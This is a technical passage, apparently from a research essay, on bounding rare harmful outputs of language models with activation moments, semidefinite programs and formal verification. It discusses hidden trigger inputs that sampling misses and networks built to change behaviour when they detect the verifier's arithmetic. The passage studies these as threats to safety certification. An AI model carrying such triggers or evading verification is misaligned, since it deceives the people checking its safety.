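Wu and Hilton already compute nearly everything this bound requires. One of their estimators, which carries no guarantee, uses a projection algorithm to find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output t. Their whitening subtracts the mean as well as rescaling the activations, so this vector's length is exactly d. The moment bound is then 1/(1 + d²).

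The algorithm returns a point that is inside the region but may not be the nearest one, so its length is at least d and the resulting probability bound may be too low. In the toy model, an algorithm that stopped at (3.3, 4.4) would give a length of 5.5 and a bound of 3.2%, but the worst case fails 3.8% of the time. The dual weights solve this problem because they give a lower bound on d.

The extra work is small. It takes one mean and one covariance matrix for each of the 24 pairings of model and input distribution, and one quadratic program for each of the 5,926 targets.

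### Several harmful outputs

A developer usually wants to rule out many outputs at once. The combined failure region is generally not convex, since a point midway between two failures may be safe. Adding the separate bounds is always valid, but it can count the same variance twice. For example, suppose a single standardised score fails when it is at least 3 or at most −3. Each side has a Cantelli bound of 0.1, and these add up to 0.2. The certificate x²/9 covers both sides and gives a bound of 1/9, or about 0.111.

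Marshall and Olkin (1960), in *A One-Sided Inequality of the Chebyshev Type*, considered failure regions of the form "x₁ ≥ 1 or x₂ ≥ 1 or … or xₖ ≥ 1" and looked for the best single quadratic certificate. Vandenberghe, Boyd and Comanor (2007), in *Generalized Chebyshev Bounds via Semidefinite Programming*, solved a much more general case. In their version, a vector x is safe if it satisfies k quadratic inequalities,

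xᵀAᵢx + 2bᵢᵀx + cᵢ < 0 for i = 1, …, k.

An activation vector counts as a failure if it violates any of the k inequalities, so the failure region is a union of k pieces, each defined by one inequality. If Aᵢ = 0, the i-th piece is a half-space.

Their semidefinite program has three kinds of unknown for each piece, which together describe part of a worst-case distribution. The number λᵢ is the probability mass in piece i. The vector zᵢ is λᵢ times the average location of that mass, and the matrix Zᵢ is λᵢ times its average of xxᵀ. The program maximises λ₁ + … + λₖ, the total probability of failure, under three conditions:

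- The mass assigned to piece i must violate the safety inequality on average, which means tr(AᵢZᵢ) + 2bᵢᵀzᵢ + cᵢλᵢ ≥ 0, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
- For each piece, the matrix with rows (Zᵢ, zᵢ) and (zᵢᵀ, λᵢ) must be positive semidefinite, as it is for any real distribution of mass.
- When we subtract all these matrices from the corresponding matrix for the whole distribution, the remainder must also be positive semidefinite. This remainder describes the mass that is left over for safe points.

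The program's answer is the exact maximum for two moments, even though the first condition only has to hold on average and so allows some of a piece's mass to lie outside it. Vandenberghe and colleagues show that, with n activations, they can always replace that piece's mass with at most 2n points that all lie inside the piece, with the same average location and no more spread. The leftover mass makes up any missing spread.

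In the two-sided example, the solution puts mass λ₁ = 1/18 at 3, λ₂ = 1/18 at −3, and the remaining 8/9 at 0. Then z₁ = 1/6, z₂ = −1/6 and Z₁ = Z₂ = 9/18 = 1/2, so the masses at 3 and −3 account for the whole variance of 1.

Vandenberghe and colleagues also give an example in the plane where five inequalities, two of them curved, define the safe set. At most 60.08% of the probability can fall outside this set, and the worst-case distribution has six points. Five are on the boundary of the safe set, where an ellipse defined by the certificate touches it, and the sixth is at the ellipse's centre. They warn that such distributions will often be unrealistic, which makes the bound too conservative.

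How much a joint bound improves on adding the separate bounds depends on the directions involved. Suppose two harmful outputs correspond to y₁ ≥ 3 and y₂ ≥ 3 in whitened space, so their directions are at right angles. The sum of the bounds is again 0.2. A distribution with mass 36/361 at (3, −1/6), the same mass at (−1/6, 3) and the rest at (−6/17, −6/17) has the required mean and covariance and produces a harmful output with probability 0.199, so no joint bound could be much lower than the sum.

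Comanor, Vandenberghe and Boyd, in *Semidefinite Programming and Multivariate Chebyshev Bounds*, apply the program to a radio receiver that has to identify which of several signals it received. If the receiver picks the signal closest to the noisy input, the set of inputs it identifies correctly is an overlap of half-spaces, like the region for a token. The program bounds the probability of an error. The equivalent case in a language model is one where only one token, such as "no", is acceptable, and each competing token contributes one inequality.

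A list of forbidden tokens is harder to handle because each token's region needs 48,261 inequalities instead of one. Replacing each region with the half-space beyond its nearest point keeps the bound valid but may loosen it. Bertsimas and Popescu's algorithm for unions of convex sets is exact. It tries a quadratic certificate, then checks that the quadratic is never negative and that its minimum over each region is at least 1. If a check fails, the algorithm uses the violated condition to narrow the search.

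For very long lists of harmful tokens, a simpler bound that doesn't depend on the number of tokens can be tighter. The average of |y|² is 512, because each of the 512 whitened coordinates has variance 1. If every harmful region is at a distance of at least d, the certificate |y|²/d² gives a bound of 512/d². For 10,000 harmful tokens, all at a distance of 100, the separate bounds add up to 10,000/10,001, which is too close to 1 to be useful, while the simpler bound is 5.1%.

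### What higher moments cost

For a single score, knowing the fourth moment improved the bound from about 1/t² to about 1/t⁴. The third and fourth moments of a vector include averages of products such as h₁h₂h₃h₄, and using all of them is much harder.

Third moments alone do not improve the bound. A certificate must never be negative, but a nonzero cubic part would make a degree-three polynomial negative far from the origin in some direction, because cubic terms change sign when the direction is reversed. The cubic part must therefore be zero, which leaves a quadratic.

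Finding the best possible bound is NP-hard from fourth moments onwards. An algorithm that always found it in a reasonable (polynomial) time could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which no such algorithm is known. In their 1999 working paper, Bertsimas and Popescu wrote that the problem becomes NP-hard at third moments, but in the 2005 published version they changed this to fourth moments when the variables can take any real value. Their 1999 proof converts a logical formula into a polynomial that can go below zero only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast test for whether a polynomial ever goes negative would therefore solve a famous hard problem in logic.

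Knowing more about the activations can also make the bound hard to compute. Many networks contain a ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero, so the activations after it are never negative. Using this restriction should tighten the bound, but it makes even the two-moment problem NP-hard. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (Rujeerapaiboon, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) notes that this is true even for a convex region defined by linear inequalities, such as the region for a single token. A developer can always ignore the restriction and keep the weaker bound 1/(1 + d²).

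The best bound is NP-hard to compute, but weaker bounds are available. The usual approach requires the certificate to be a sum of squares, as in the one-variable case. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as safe but generally loose when there are several variables. The looseness can also be understood through the moments. For means and covariances, if the moment matrix is positive semidefinite, some distribution has those moments. For higher moments of a vector, Bertsimas, Popescu and Sethuraman explain in *Moment Problems and Semidefinite Optimization* that the matrix conditions are necessary, but they could not show that the conditions are sufficient. The program may therefore be maximising over lists of moments that no distribution could have.

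The problem is also too large for a standard solver. With n activations, there are (n + 4)(n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/24 moments up to the fourth order, counting the constant 1, which is about 2.9 billion for n = 512. The matrix for the sum of squares has one row for each product of at most two activations, or 131,841 rows in total. A large computer could store that matrix, which takes about 139 gigabytes at ordinary precision. But a standard solver also has to solve a system of about 2.9 billion equations at every step, and writing out that system in full would take more than 8 × 10¹⁸ numbers.

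Choosing a direction first takes one additional number instead of 2.9 billion. The failure region lies entirely beyond the boundary at v, so any one-variable bound on X = v·y/d also bounds the probability of failure. In the toy model, if the combination 7h₁ + 8h₂ has a kurtosis of at most 3, the one-variable formula gives a bound of 2/(24² + 2), or about 0.35%, compared with 3.8% from two moments.

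The direction that gives the lowest bound with two moments may not do so with four, because a much lower kurtosis can outweigh a slightly shorter distance. Every direction gives a valid bound if its moments are correct, so a developer can try several and keep the lowest bound. A compromise is to keep ten directions and use all their joint moments up to fourth order, which requires only 1,001 moments and a matrix with 66 rows.

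### Harm in a long answer

Whether an output is harmful usually depends on the whole answer. At temperature 0, we can stack the final activations from every generation step into one vector, and each possible answer corresponds to a convex region. The failure region is the union of the regions for all harmful answers. A 200-token answer needs a vector of 102,400 activations, and there are 48,262²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹³⁷, possible answers of this length. It is therefore infeasible to list all the harmful ones and solve a quadratic program for each.

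(A higher temperature doesn't change the geometry much. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding random noise from a known distribution to every logit and choosing the largest total, so the inequalities remain linear in the activations and the noise together.)

One solution is to have a detector grade the complete answer and to bound the detector's score as a single variable. This ignores the geometry of the original model's activations, but the detector's activations may have some usable geometry of their own. In the earlier example of buggy code, GPT-4 is the detector, and its reply ends with "yes" when its final activations lie in a convex region. If the comparison is only between "yes" and "no", the region is a half-space, and the mean and variance of one logit difference are enough for the bound. But these moments are averages over all the inputs and all the original model's answers,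 so they depend on both models and on every generation step.

When a single step can be harmful on its own, for instance by calling a forbidden tool, a developer can instead bound each step and add the results. The coding firm from the earlier example wanted a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁸. If each task takes 1,000 steps and the firm divides that probability equally among them, each step must have a bound of 10⁻¹¹. This raises the required distance from 10,000 to about 316,000 standard deviations with two moments, or from about 119 to 669 with a kurtosis of at most 3. Adding bounds also misses harm from steps that look harmless individually but are harmful in combination, such as writing a program split across several files, so catching it requires a score for the whole run.

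If harm requires several particular steps, the stacked vector gives a better bound than any one step. Suppose a dangerous command has five tokens, the region for each token is at a whitened distance of 10, and the activations at different steps are uncorrelated. The squared distances then add up to d² = 500, so the bound is 1/501, compared with 1/101 for a single step. If the steps were independent, the five bounds would multiply to about 10⁻¹⁰. But zero covariance does not imply independence, and there is a distribution with these moments in which the model writes the whole command with probability 1/501.

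## Where would the moments come from, and can they be certified?

A moment bound is only as reliable as the moments used to compute it. An easy way to estimate them is to run the model on many random inputs and average the activations and their products, but this can't give a guarantee at the low probabilities that matter. A developer could instead derive the moments from the model's weights and the input distribution. This can give a guarantee, but so far researchers have managed comparable proofs only for small networks or narrow input distributions.

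### What sampling cannot rule out

Suppose one model never fails, and a second model behaves identically except on a set of trigger inputs with total probability p, where it fails. A sample of n random inputs misses all the triggers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When that happens, the developer records exactly the same outputs and activations for both models.

This limits every procedure that turns samples into an upper bound. Suppose a procedure is valid at 95% confidence, meaning that for every model its bound is too low at most 5% of the time. Suppose also that its bound on the harmless model is below p more than half the time. If we place the second model's triggers at random, the procedure gives the same bound on both models whenever the sample misses the triggers, so its bound on the second model is too low with probability more than ½(1 − p)ⁿ. This probability can be at most 5%, so (1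 − p)ⁿ must be below 0.1, which means that p is above about ln 10/n, or 2.3/n. Assuming that each individual input has negligible probability, no such procedure can give a bound below about 2.3/n more than half the time on the harmless model.

For n = 2¹⁶ = 65,536, the limit is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, but every target in Wu and Hilton's test bed has a probability below 10⁻⁵. The 3/n rule, which only requires counting failures, gives 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, within about 30% of the best possible result. Recording the activations doesn't help, however many moments the developer computes from them.

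If the score has no known maximum, samples can't give an upper bound on its mean. A trigger with probability 10⁻⁶ and a score of 10⁹ adds 1,000 to the mean, and 65,536 samples will probably miss it. A higher score would raise the mean further without making the trigger more likely to be sampled.

### A trigger that makes the kurtosis wrong

Suppose a score follows a standard Gaussian, except that with probability 10⁻⁶ a hidden trigger sets it to 100, which is also the failure threshold. A sample of 65,536 inputs misses the trigger with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁶⁵⁵³⁶, or about 94%. The developer then measures a mean near 0, a variance near 1 and a kurtosis near 3. The kurtosis formula gives

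2/((100² − 1)² + 2) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸,

which is 50 times lower than the true failure probability.

With the true moments, the same formula gives a bound only 2% above the true probability. The trigger adds 10⁻⁶ × 100² = 0.01 to the variance and 10⁻⁶ × 100⁴ = 100 to the fourth moment. The kurtosis is therefore about 103/1.01² ≈ 101, and the threshold is 99.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a bound of 1.02 × 10⁻⁶.

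A sample that includes the trigger also gives the wrong kurtosis. A single score of 100 among 65,536 raises the measured kurtosis to about 1,150. The developer therefore measures either about 3 or more than 1,000, never a value close to the correct 101.

The two-moment bound still holds despite the error. The missing 0.01 hardly changes the variance, so the bound is about 10⁻⁴ with or without it. But the bound holds only because 10⁻⁴ is above the limit of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the threshold and the trigger score were both 1,000, the two-moment bound from a clean sample would be 10⁻⁶. A trigger with probability 10⁻⁵ would make that bound false, and the sample would miss the trigger 52% of the time.

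A bound computed from 65,536 samples drops below 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ when the threshold is more than about 169 standard deviations above the mean if the bound uses two moments, or about 15.5 if it also uses a measured kurtosis of 3. The data can't support bounds below 3.5 × 10⁻⁵.

### Why exact moments are hard to compute

A developer who has the weights and a formal input distribution has, in principle, everything needed to calculate the moments exactly. The difficulty is the amount of computation. Alignment Research Center points out that accurately estimating the average output of a function is at least NP-hard, even when each individual output is quick to compute. Its example uses logical formulas such as

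(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Of the 32 ways to set the five variables to true or false, 20 make this formula true, so a random setting satisfies it with probability 5/8.

A small ReLU network can evaluate the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₄) equals 1 if the first bracket is false and 0 otherwise. Two similar neurons check the other brackets. If their outputs are v₁, v₂ and v₃, the second-layer neuron max(0, 1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃) equals 1 exactly when the whole formula is true, so its mean output is 5/8.

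The first layer's moments are easy to calculate because each neuron depends on only three variables, but the second-layer neuron depends on all of them. With hundreds of variables and brackets, deciding whether its mean is zero amounts to deciding whether any setting of the variables satisfies the formula, which is an NP-hard problem. A sample can show that the mean is small, but not that it is zero. The difference matters when a later layer multiplies the neuron's output by a huge weight, which can turn a tiny probability into a large moment.

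Exact formulas become possible if polynomials replace the ReLUs, but they are still impractical. If each layer squares its inputs, the square of an activation after four layers is a polynomial of degree 32 in the network's inputs. With 512 inputs, a general polynomial of this degree has about 5 × 10⁵¹ coefficients.

Keeping only a few moments at each layer makes the calculation manageable but loses information. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which the first layer passes on its input x together with a scrambled bit h(x), which is 1 for half of all inputs. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two bits agree, which they always do. A calculation that treats the bits as independent gives a probability of 50% instead of 100%. Without assuming independence or knowing how the bits are related, one can guarantee only that the probability is between 0 and 1.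 *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) approximates activation moments from the weights with a small average error over random networks, but a small average error does not certify the moments of any particular network.

The hardness results concern the worst case. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that bounding output probabilities is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, but that this does not determine which problems can be solved in practice.

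### What researchers have proved about real networks

Several groups have proved upper bounds on failure probabilities from a network's weights, mostly without computing activation moments. Their results give an idea of what it would take to certify the moments.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, start from the moments of the input, which are known exactly from the input distribution. By the same argument that gave the bound of 512/d² for 512 activations, an input with n coordinates is more than √(n/δ) from the mean in whitened space with probability at most δ. The remaining inputs form an ellipsoid, and if the network is safe on all of them, it fails with probability at most δ. To check this, they describe each ReLU, y = max(0, x), by the conditions y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy, and use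 a weighted combination of these conditions to form a semidefinite program. Any network this program certifies is safe on the ellipsoid, but it may fail to certify some safe networks.

They tested the method on networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, and computed regions that contain at least 95% of the outputs. A much smaller failure probability δ requires a much larger ellipsoid. For two inputs and δ = 10⁻⁸, the ellipsoid extends about 14,000 standard deviations in every direction, compared with 6.1 if the inputs are known to be Gaussian.

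The ellipsoid gives no useful bound for random text. The usual vector for a token has a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. If the input distribution draws every token uniformly, all prompts encoded this way are at the same whitened distance from the mean. No ellipsoid of this shape can separate the failing prompts from the others, so the bound is 100%.

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, consider an image classifier whose input is one fixed image plus random noise. They use existing software to find a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the classifier's margin over a rival class as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and within ±ε, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error to

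exp(−m²/(2ε²|A|²)),

where m is the average of the linear function and A is the vector of its coefficients. Because this falls exponentially, very small probabilities cost little extra. The ratio m/(ε|A|) must be 4.3 for a bound of 10⁻⁴ and 6.1 for 10⁻⁸. The independence is also certain here, because the person who defines the input distribution chooses it.

The method's weak point is the linear function, which fits less well as the network gets deeper. Weng and colleagues calculated on a laptop how much larger ε could be if they accepted a failure probability of 0.01% instead of requiring zero. The increase was 76% for a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, 34% for a four-layer one, and 11% for a seven-layer network that classifies small photographs, all with 1,024 neurons per layer.

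Their results for Gaussian noise are less secure. The linear function is valid only while every pixel stays within ±ε, and they set ε to at least three standard deviations. At three standard deviations, each pixel stays within that range 99.7% of the time. Each handwritten digit image in their dataset has 784 pixels, so if the noise is independent, all of them stay within the range only about 12% of the time.

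Boetius and colleagues allow a wider range of inputs. Their algorithm divides the input space into boxes and calculates guaranteed limits on the network's output over each one. If the limits show that a whole box is safe or that all of it fails, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the safe or failing total. Otherwise it splits the box and checks each part. The upper bound on the probability of failure is 1 minus the safe total. This bound is valid at every step, so the algorithm can stop at any time.

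They tried this on networks from a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For one network, the upper bound was 3.31% after ten seconds, 1.55% after a minute and 0.29% after an hour on a desktop computer without a GPU. The true failure rate was 0.15%, which another group's exact algorithm took more than 12 hours to compute. Running time depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons. On a task of predicting people's incomes, the algorithm handled seven input variables in under half an hour but did not finish within an hour with eight. With four inputs, networks with up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as small ones.

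To prove a bound of 10⁻⁸ in this way, the undecided boxes must have a total probability below 10⁻⁸. In a layer with 512 activations, splitting every coordinate once would create 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, boxes.

Newer methods use better-chosen splits. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) split on whether the input to a hidden ReLU is negative, which makes that ReLU linear in each half. For ReLU networks, their algorithm eventually settles any question that has a definite answer, and they report better results than earlier methods on networks with medium to large numbers of inputs. However, k undecided ReLUs can require up to 2ᵏ cases. For some input distributions, they also suggest estimating each case's probability by sampling, but the result would then no longer be certain.

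Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, sample points near the boundary between safe and failing inputs and use them to decide where to split the input space into boxes. The sampling doesn't make the result less rigorous, because the proof for each box doesn't depend on how the box was chosen. This method is up to ten times faster than simple splitting. For Gaussian inputs, they start from a bounded region containing, for example, 99.999% of the probability. A valid upper bound then has to include the probability outside that region, which is up to 10⁻⁵.

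By contrast, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to tighten the limits on the network's output. The limits then hold only at a stated confidence, and the samples can miss a rare trigger that pushes the output outside them, just as ordinary tests can.

The result closest to a language model comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers of width 32 to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so they could check them all, which took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per model. The average error rate was 0.08%.

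They then used what they had learned about how the networks work to look for shorter proofs. A proof with 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, gave an upper bound of 4.7% on the error rate. Another with 2²¹ operations gave 30%. The gap comes from parts of the network that they couldn't explain, which look like small random noise. A proof has to cover the case where the noise in different parts combines in the worst possible way, so the total can be large even when the actual effect is tiny.

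Their general method bounds the average of any formally specified score, so it could bound a moment directly. However, noise would still accumulate.

| Work | Network | Inputs | Proved limit on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlyab and colleagues | One hidden layer, up to 50 neurons | 2 numbers | 5% |
| Weng and colleagues | Up to 5 layers of 2,048 neurons | Bounded noise around one image | 0.01% |
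| Boetius and colleagues | 6 layers of 50 neurons | 5 numbers | 0.29% (true rate 0.15%) |
| Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformer, width 32 | 4 tokens, vocabulary of 64 | 0.08% by checking every input, 4.7% by a shorter proof |

The smallest of these limits is 10⁻⁴, and it applies only to noise around a single image. The coding firm in the earlier example needs 10⁻⁸ for a much larger model and a much broader range of inputs.

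Proofs about weights can also fail because of rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the computer running them and change their behaviour accordingly. None of the verification programs the team tested caught this. A certified moment would therefore have to describe the calculation that the deployed hardware actually performs, because the hardware could trigger a change in behaviour.

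### Moments known only within intervals

A proof from the weights would probably give a range for each moment instead of an exact value. The semidefinite program can handle this with a small change. Suppose moment mᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, and the certificate is q(x) = λ₀ + λ₁x + … + λₖxᵏ. Its average is largest when mᵢ equals uᵢ for every positive coefficient and lᵢ for every negative one. If we write λᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, with neither part negative, the program becomes:

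minimise λ₀ + Σ(aᵢuᵢ − bᵢlᵢ), subject to the same conditions on q as before.

This is still linear in the unknowns, so the program remains convex. If a moment has only an upper limit, bᵢ must be zero, which gives the earlier rule that its coefficient must not be negative.

For a single score, moderate uncertainty about the moments loosens the bound only slightly. The certificate for t = 2 and κ = 3 was (9x⁴ − 6x² + 1)/121. If E[X⁴] is at most 3 and E[X²] could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the worst case is E[X⁴] = 3 and E[X²] = 0.9, which raises the bound from 18.2% to (27 − 5.4 + 1)/121, or 18.7%.

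The bound for the toy model with two activations is also fairly robust to errors in the moments. If each mean, variance and covariance could be wrong by up to 0.1, the worst case has means of −5.9 and −0.9, variances of 4.1 and 2.1, and a covariance of −1.9. The squared whitened distance then falls from 25 to 19.3, and the bound rises from 3.8% to 4.9%.

Small errors in the covariance matrix of 512 activations can add up to a large error in the variance of a combination of them. If every entry of the matrix could be wrong by η, the variance of a combination with weights w₁, …, w₅₁₂ could be wrong by η(|w₁| + … + |w₅₁₂|)². For equal weights whose squares add up to 1, this is 512η. Suppose failure requires such a combination to rise 10 units above its mean, and its true variance is 0.001. The bound computed from the true variance is then 10⁻⁵. If η is 0.001, the variance could be as high as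 0.513, and the bound becomes 0.5%. The whitened distance is largest when failure requires movement in directions where the activations hardly vary, and in those directions a given error raises the bound by the largest factor. It would be better to choose a direction first and then prove a limit on the variance along it.

Samples can also give intervals for the moments if the score has a known range, but the moments then offer no advantage. Suppose |X| never exceeds 100, and failure occurs at 100. For a quantity between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the true average exceeds the average of 65,536 samples by at most 0.0048B. For X², B is 10⁴, so a sample average of 1 gives an upper limit of about 49 on E[X²]. The certificate x²/100² then gives a bound of 0.49%. For X⁴, B is 10⁸, and the certificate x⁴/100⁴ gives 0.48%. The 3/n rule gives 0.0046% from the same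 runs, about a hundred times lower. More refined inequalities would narrow the gap, but the limit of 2.3/n would still apply.

The boxes used by Boetius and colleagues could supply intervals that are certain to contain the moments. To get the upper limit, one would multiply each box's probability by the largest value that X² or X⁴ could take there, then add up the results. A box of probability 10⁻⁵ in which |X| might reach 1,000 would add 10 to the upper limit on E[X²] and 10⁷ to the limit on E[X⁴]. Higher moments give stronger bounds, but they require the verifier to examine much rarer inputs.

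Certified moments are hard to get for a more basic reason. If failure means a score X of at least t, and it happens with probability p, then failures contribute at least p·t⁴ to E[X⁴]. A proof that E[X⁴] is at most m is therefore already a proof that p is at most m/t⁴. For the coding firm, a kurtosis of 3 gave a bound of 10⁻⁸ at a threshold of 119 standard deviations. A trigger that occurs with probability 10⁻⁸ and raises the score to that threshold would add 10⁻⁸ × 119⁴, or about 2, to the fourth moment. To prove that the kurtosis is at most 3 rather than, say, 5, the firm would have to examine the network closely enough to rule out triggers that rare.

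## How loose are the bounds when the true probability is known?

Even if a developer knew the exact moments, the bound could be far above the true failure probability. To measure the gap, we need a distribution whose tail we can calculate. The Gaussian is the natural choice, and its tail is thin enough to make failures very rare.

### A Gaussian score with a threshold at six

A standard Gaussian score reaches t = 6 with probability 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the developer knows its first 2k moments and nothing else, the highest failure probability consistent with them has a formula based on the Hermite polynomials. These start with He₀(x) = 1 and He₁(x) = x, and each later one comes from the two before it:

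Heⱼ₊₁(x) = x·Heⱼ(x) − j·Heⱼ₋₁(x).

So He₂(x) = x² − 1 and He₃(x) = x³ − 3x. For a standard Gaussian X, the average of Heᵢ(X)·Heⱼ(X) is 0 when i and j differ, and j! when they are equal. The sharp bound is

Pr[X ≥ t] ≤ 1/S, where S = He₀(t)²/0! + He₁(t)²/1! + … + Heₖ(t)²/k!,

provided that t is beyond the largest zero of Heₖ.

We can prove it with a certificate. Let K(x) be the sum of Heⱼ(x)·Heⱼ(t)/j! for j from 0 to k, so that K(t) = S, and take q(x) = K(x)²/S². Since q is a square, it is never negative, and q(t) = 1. The cross terms in the average of K(X)² vanish and the remaining terms add up to S, so the average of q is S/S² = 1/S. When t is beyond the largest zero of Heₖ, all k roots of K are real and below t. K therefore grows to the right of t, and q stays above 1 there. The worst-case distribution puts all its mass on t and those k roots.

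With k = 1 the bound is Cantelli's certificate, and with k = 2 it is Zelen's formula for zero skewness and a kurtosis of 3. The general result is one of the Chebyshev–Markov–Stieltjes inequalities. Stieltjes published his own proof in the same year as Markov and, according to *The impact of Stieltjes' work on continued fractions and orthogonal polynomials*, later acknowledged that Markov had been first. *The Christoffel-Darboux Kernel* (2008) proves the result for any distribution with finite moments, using that distribution's orthogonal polynomials in place of Hermite's.

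The first four Hermite polynomials equal 1, 6, 35 and 198 at t = 6. S is therefore 1 + 36 = 37 for two moments, 37 + 35²/2 = 649.5 for four, and 649.5 + 198²/6 = 7,183.5 for six. The table continues the calculation, and its last column gives the distance at which each bound drops to 10⁻⁹.

| Gaussian moments known | Largest possible Pr[X ≥ 6] | Multiple of the true probability | Standard deviations needed for a bound of 10⁻⁹ |
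|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 27 million | 31,600 |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 million | 211 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 140,000 | 43 |
| 8 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 18,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 | 13 |
| 12 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 680 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 16 | 6.7 |
| All | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 6.0 |

At this threshold, the formula applies to at most 26 moments, because the largest zero of He₁₄ is about 6.09. With 26 moments, the bound is still 8.3 × 10⁻⁹, more than eight times the true value.

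The gap arises because very different distributions can share the same first four moments. The worst case for four moments puts probability 0.58 on 0.81, 0.42 on −1.16 and 0.0015 on 6. This three-point distribution has the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis as a Gaussian. The point at 6 supplies about two-thirds of the fourth moment, whereas in a Gaussian that share would come almost entirely from ordinary scores two or three standard deviations from the mean.

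Moments also can't prove that failure is possible. *A differential version of the Chebyshev-Markov-Stieltjes inequalities* (2014) describes a single distribution that attains both the upper and lower limits. With 20 moments and t = 6, this distribution reaches 6 with probability 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and never exceeds 6. If the threshold were slightly higher, the same 20 moments would be consistent with a model that never fails.

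Statisticians sometimes describe moments as highly informative about tails, which is true of absolute differences in probability but not of ratios. Lindsay and Basak (2000), in *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)*, revived an old limit on how much two distributions with the same first 2k moments can differ. According to John D. Cook's mathematics site, the two distributions' probabilities of falling at or below x differ by at most 1/(vᵀM⁻¹v), where v is the column of powers (1, x, …, xᵏ) and M is the matrix of moments. For Gaussian moments, vᵀM⁻¹v is the same sum S, with x in place of t. With 20 moments, the limit is 0.37 at the mean and 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ at six standard deviations. The limit is far smaller in the tail than at the centre, but it is still too large for a developer who needs to tell 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁸.

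### Rarer failures make the gap wider

For a fixed number of moments, the ratio of the bound to the true probability grows without limit as the threshold t rises. Far from the mean, the bound from 2k Gaussian moments falls roughly as k!/t²ᵏ, while the Gaussian tail falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), which is eventually faster than any power of t. At t = 3, the two-moment bound is 74 times the true probability. At t = 7.65, the true probability is 10⁻¹⁴, the level required for the mass-market chatbot, but the two-moment bound is 1.7%, more than a trillion times too high. Raising the threshold from 6 to 7.65 makes the failure 100,000 times rarer but lowers this bound only from 2.7% to 1.7%.

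The last column of the table shows how far from failure a model must be for a developer to certify it. A Gaussian score fails less than once in a billion inputs if its mean is six standard deviations from failure. To certify that rate from only the mean and variance, the developer would need a model about 5,000 times further from failure. If the kurtosis is at most 3, the inverted formula of Li and colleagues reduces the required distance to 211 standard deviations, the same as in the table's row for four moments.

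Moment bounds are tight when the real distribution resembles the worst case. For the score with a hidden trigger in the previous section, the bound from the true moments was only 2% above the true probability, because the failures produced most of the kurtosis. The bounds are very loose when rare failures are the far end of a smooth tail.

### What the test bed would give

If the final activations in Wu and Hilton's test bed were Gaussian, a target's true probability would be at most the Gaussian tail beyond its whitened distance d, because its failure region lies entirely beyond a flat boundary at that distance. A target with probability 10⁻⁵, the top of the test bed's range, would then be at most 4.26 standard deviations away, and its two-moment bound would be at least 5.2%. At the bottom of the range, 10⁻⁹, the distance would be at most 6.00 and the bound at least 2.7%. These minimum bounds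 differ by a factor of less than two, although the probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000.

A tester with no access to the activations could do better with little work. By the 3/n rule, about 110 runs without a harmful output are enough to state with 95% confidence that p is below 2.7%. Wu and Hilton's full budget of runs gives a limit about 600 times lower. If the moments were known exactly, the moment bound would be certain rather than 95% certain, but that gain in confidence is too small to justify such a loose bound.

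Knowing that the kurtosis along the nearest direction is at most 3 would lower these figures to about 0.7% and 0.16%.

The bounds look even looser when we add them up. Only one token can have the highest logit, so the true probabilities of all 48,262 tokens add up to 1. If each token had a bound of 2.7%, the bounds would add up to about 1,300. Even for a token much rarer than the targets, with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound could be no lower than 0.22% with Gaussian activations, and 48,262 bounds of that size add up to 106. Valid bounds can add up to more than 1 because each has its own worst-case distribution, and no single distribution could make all these tokens so common at once.

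The 512/d² certificate for long lists of tokens avoids the summation but is useless at these distances, because it gives a bound below 1 only if every harmful region is more than 22.6 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian variable falls that far from its mean in a given direction with probability 10⁻¹¹³.

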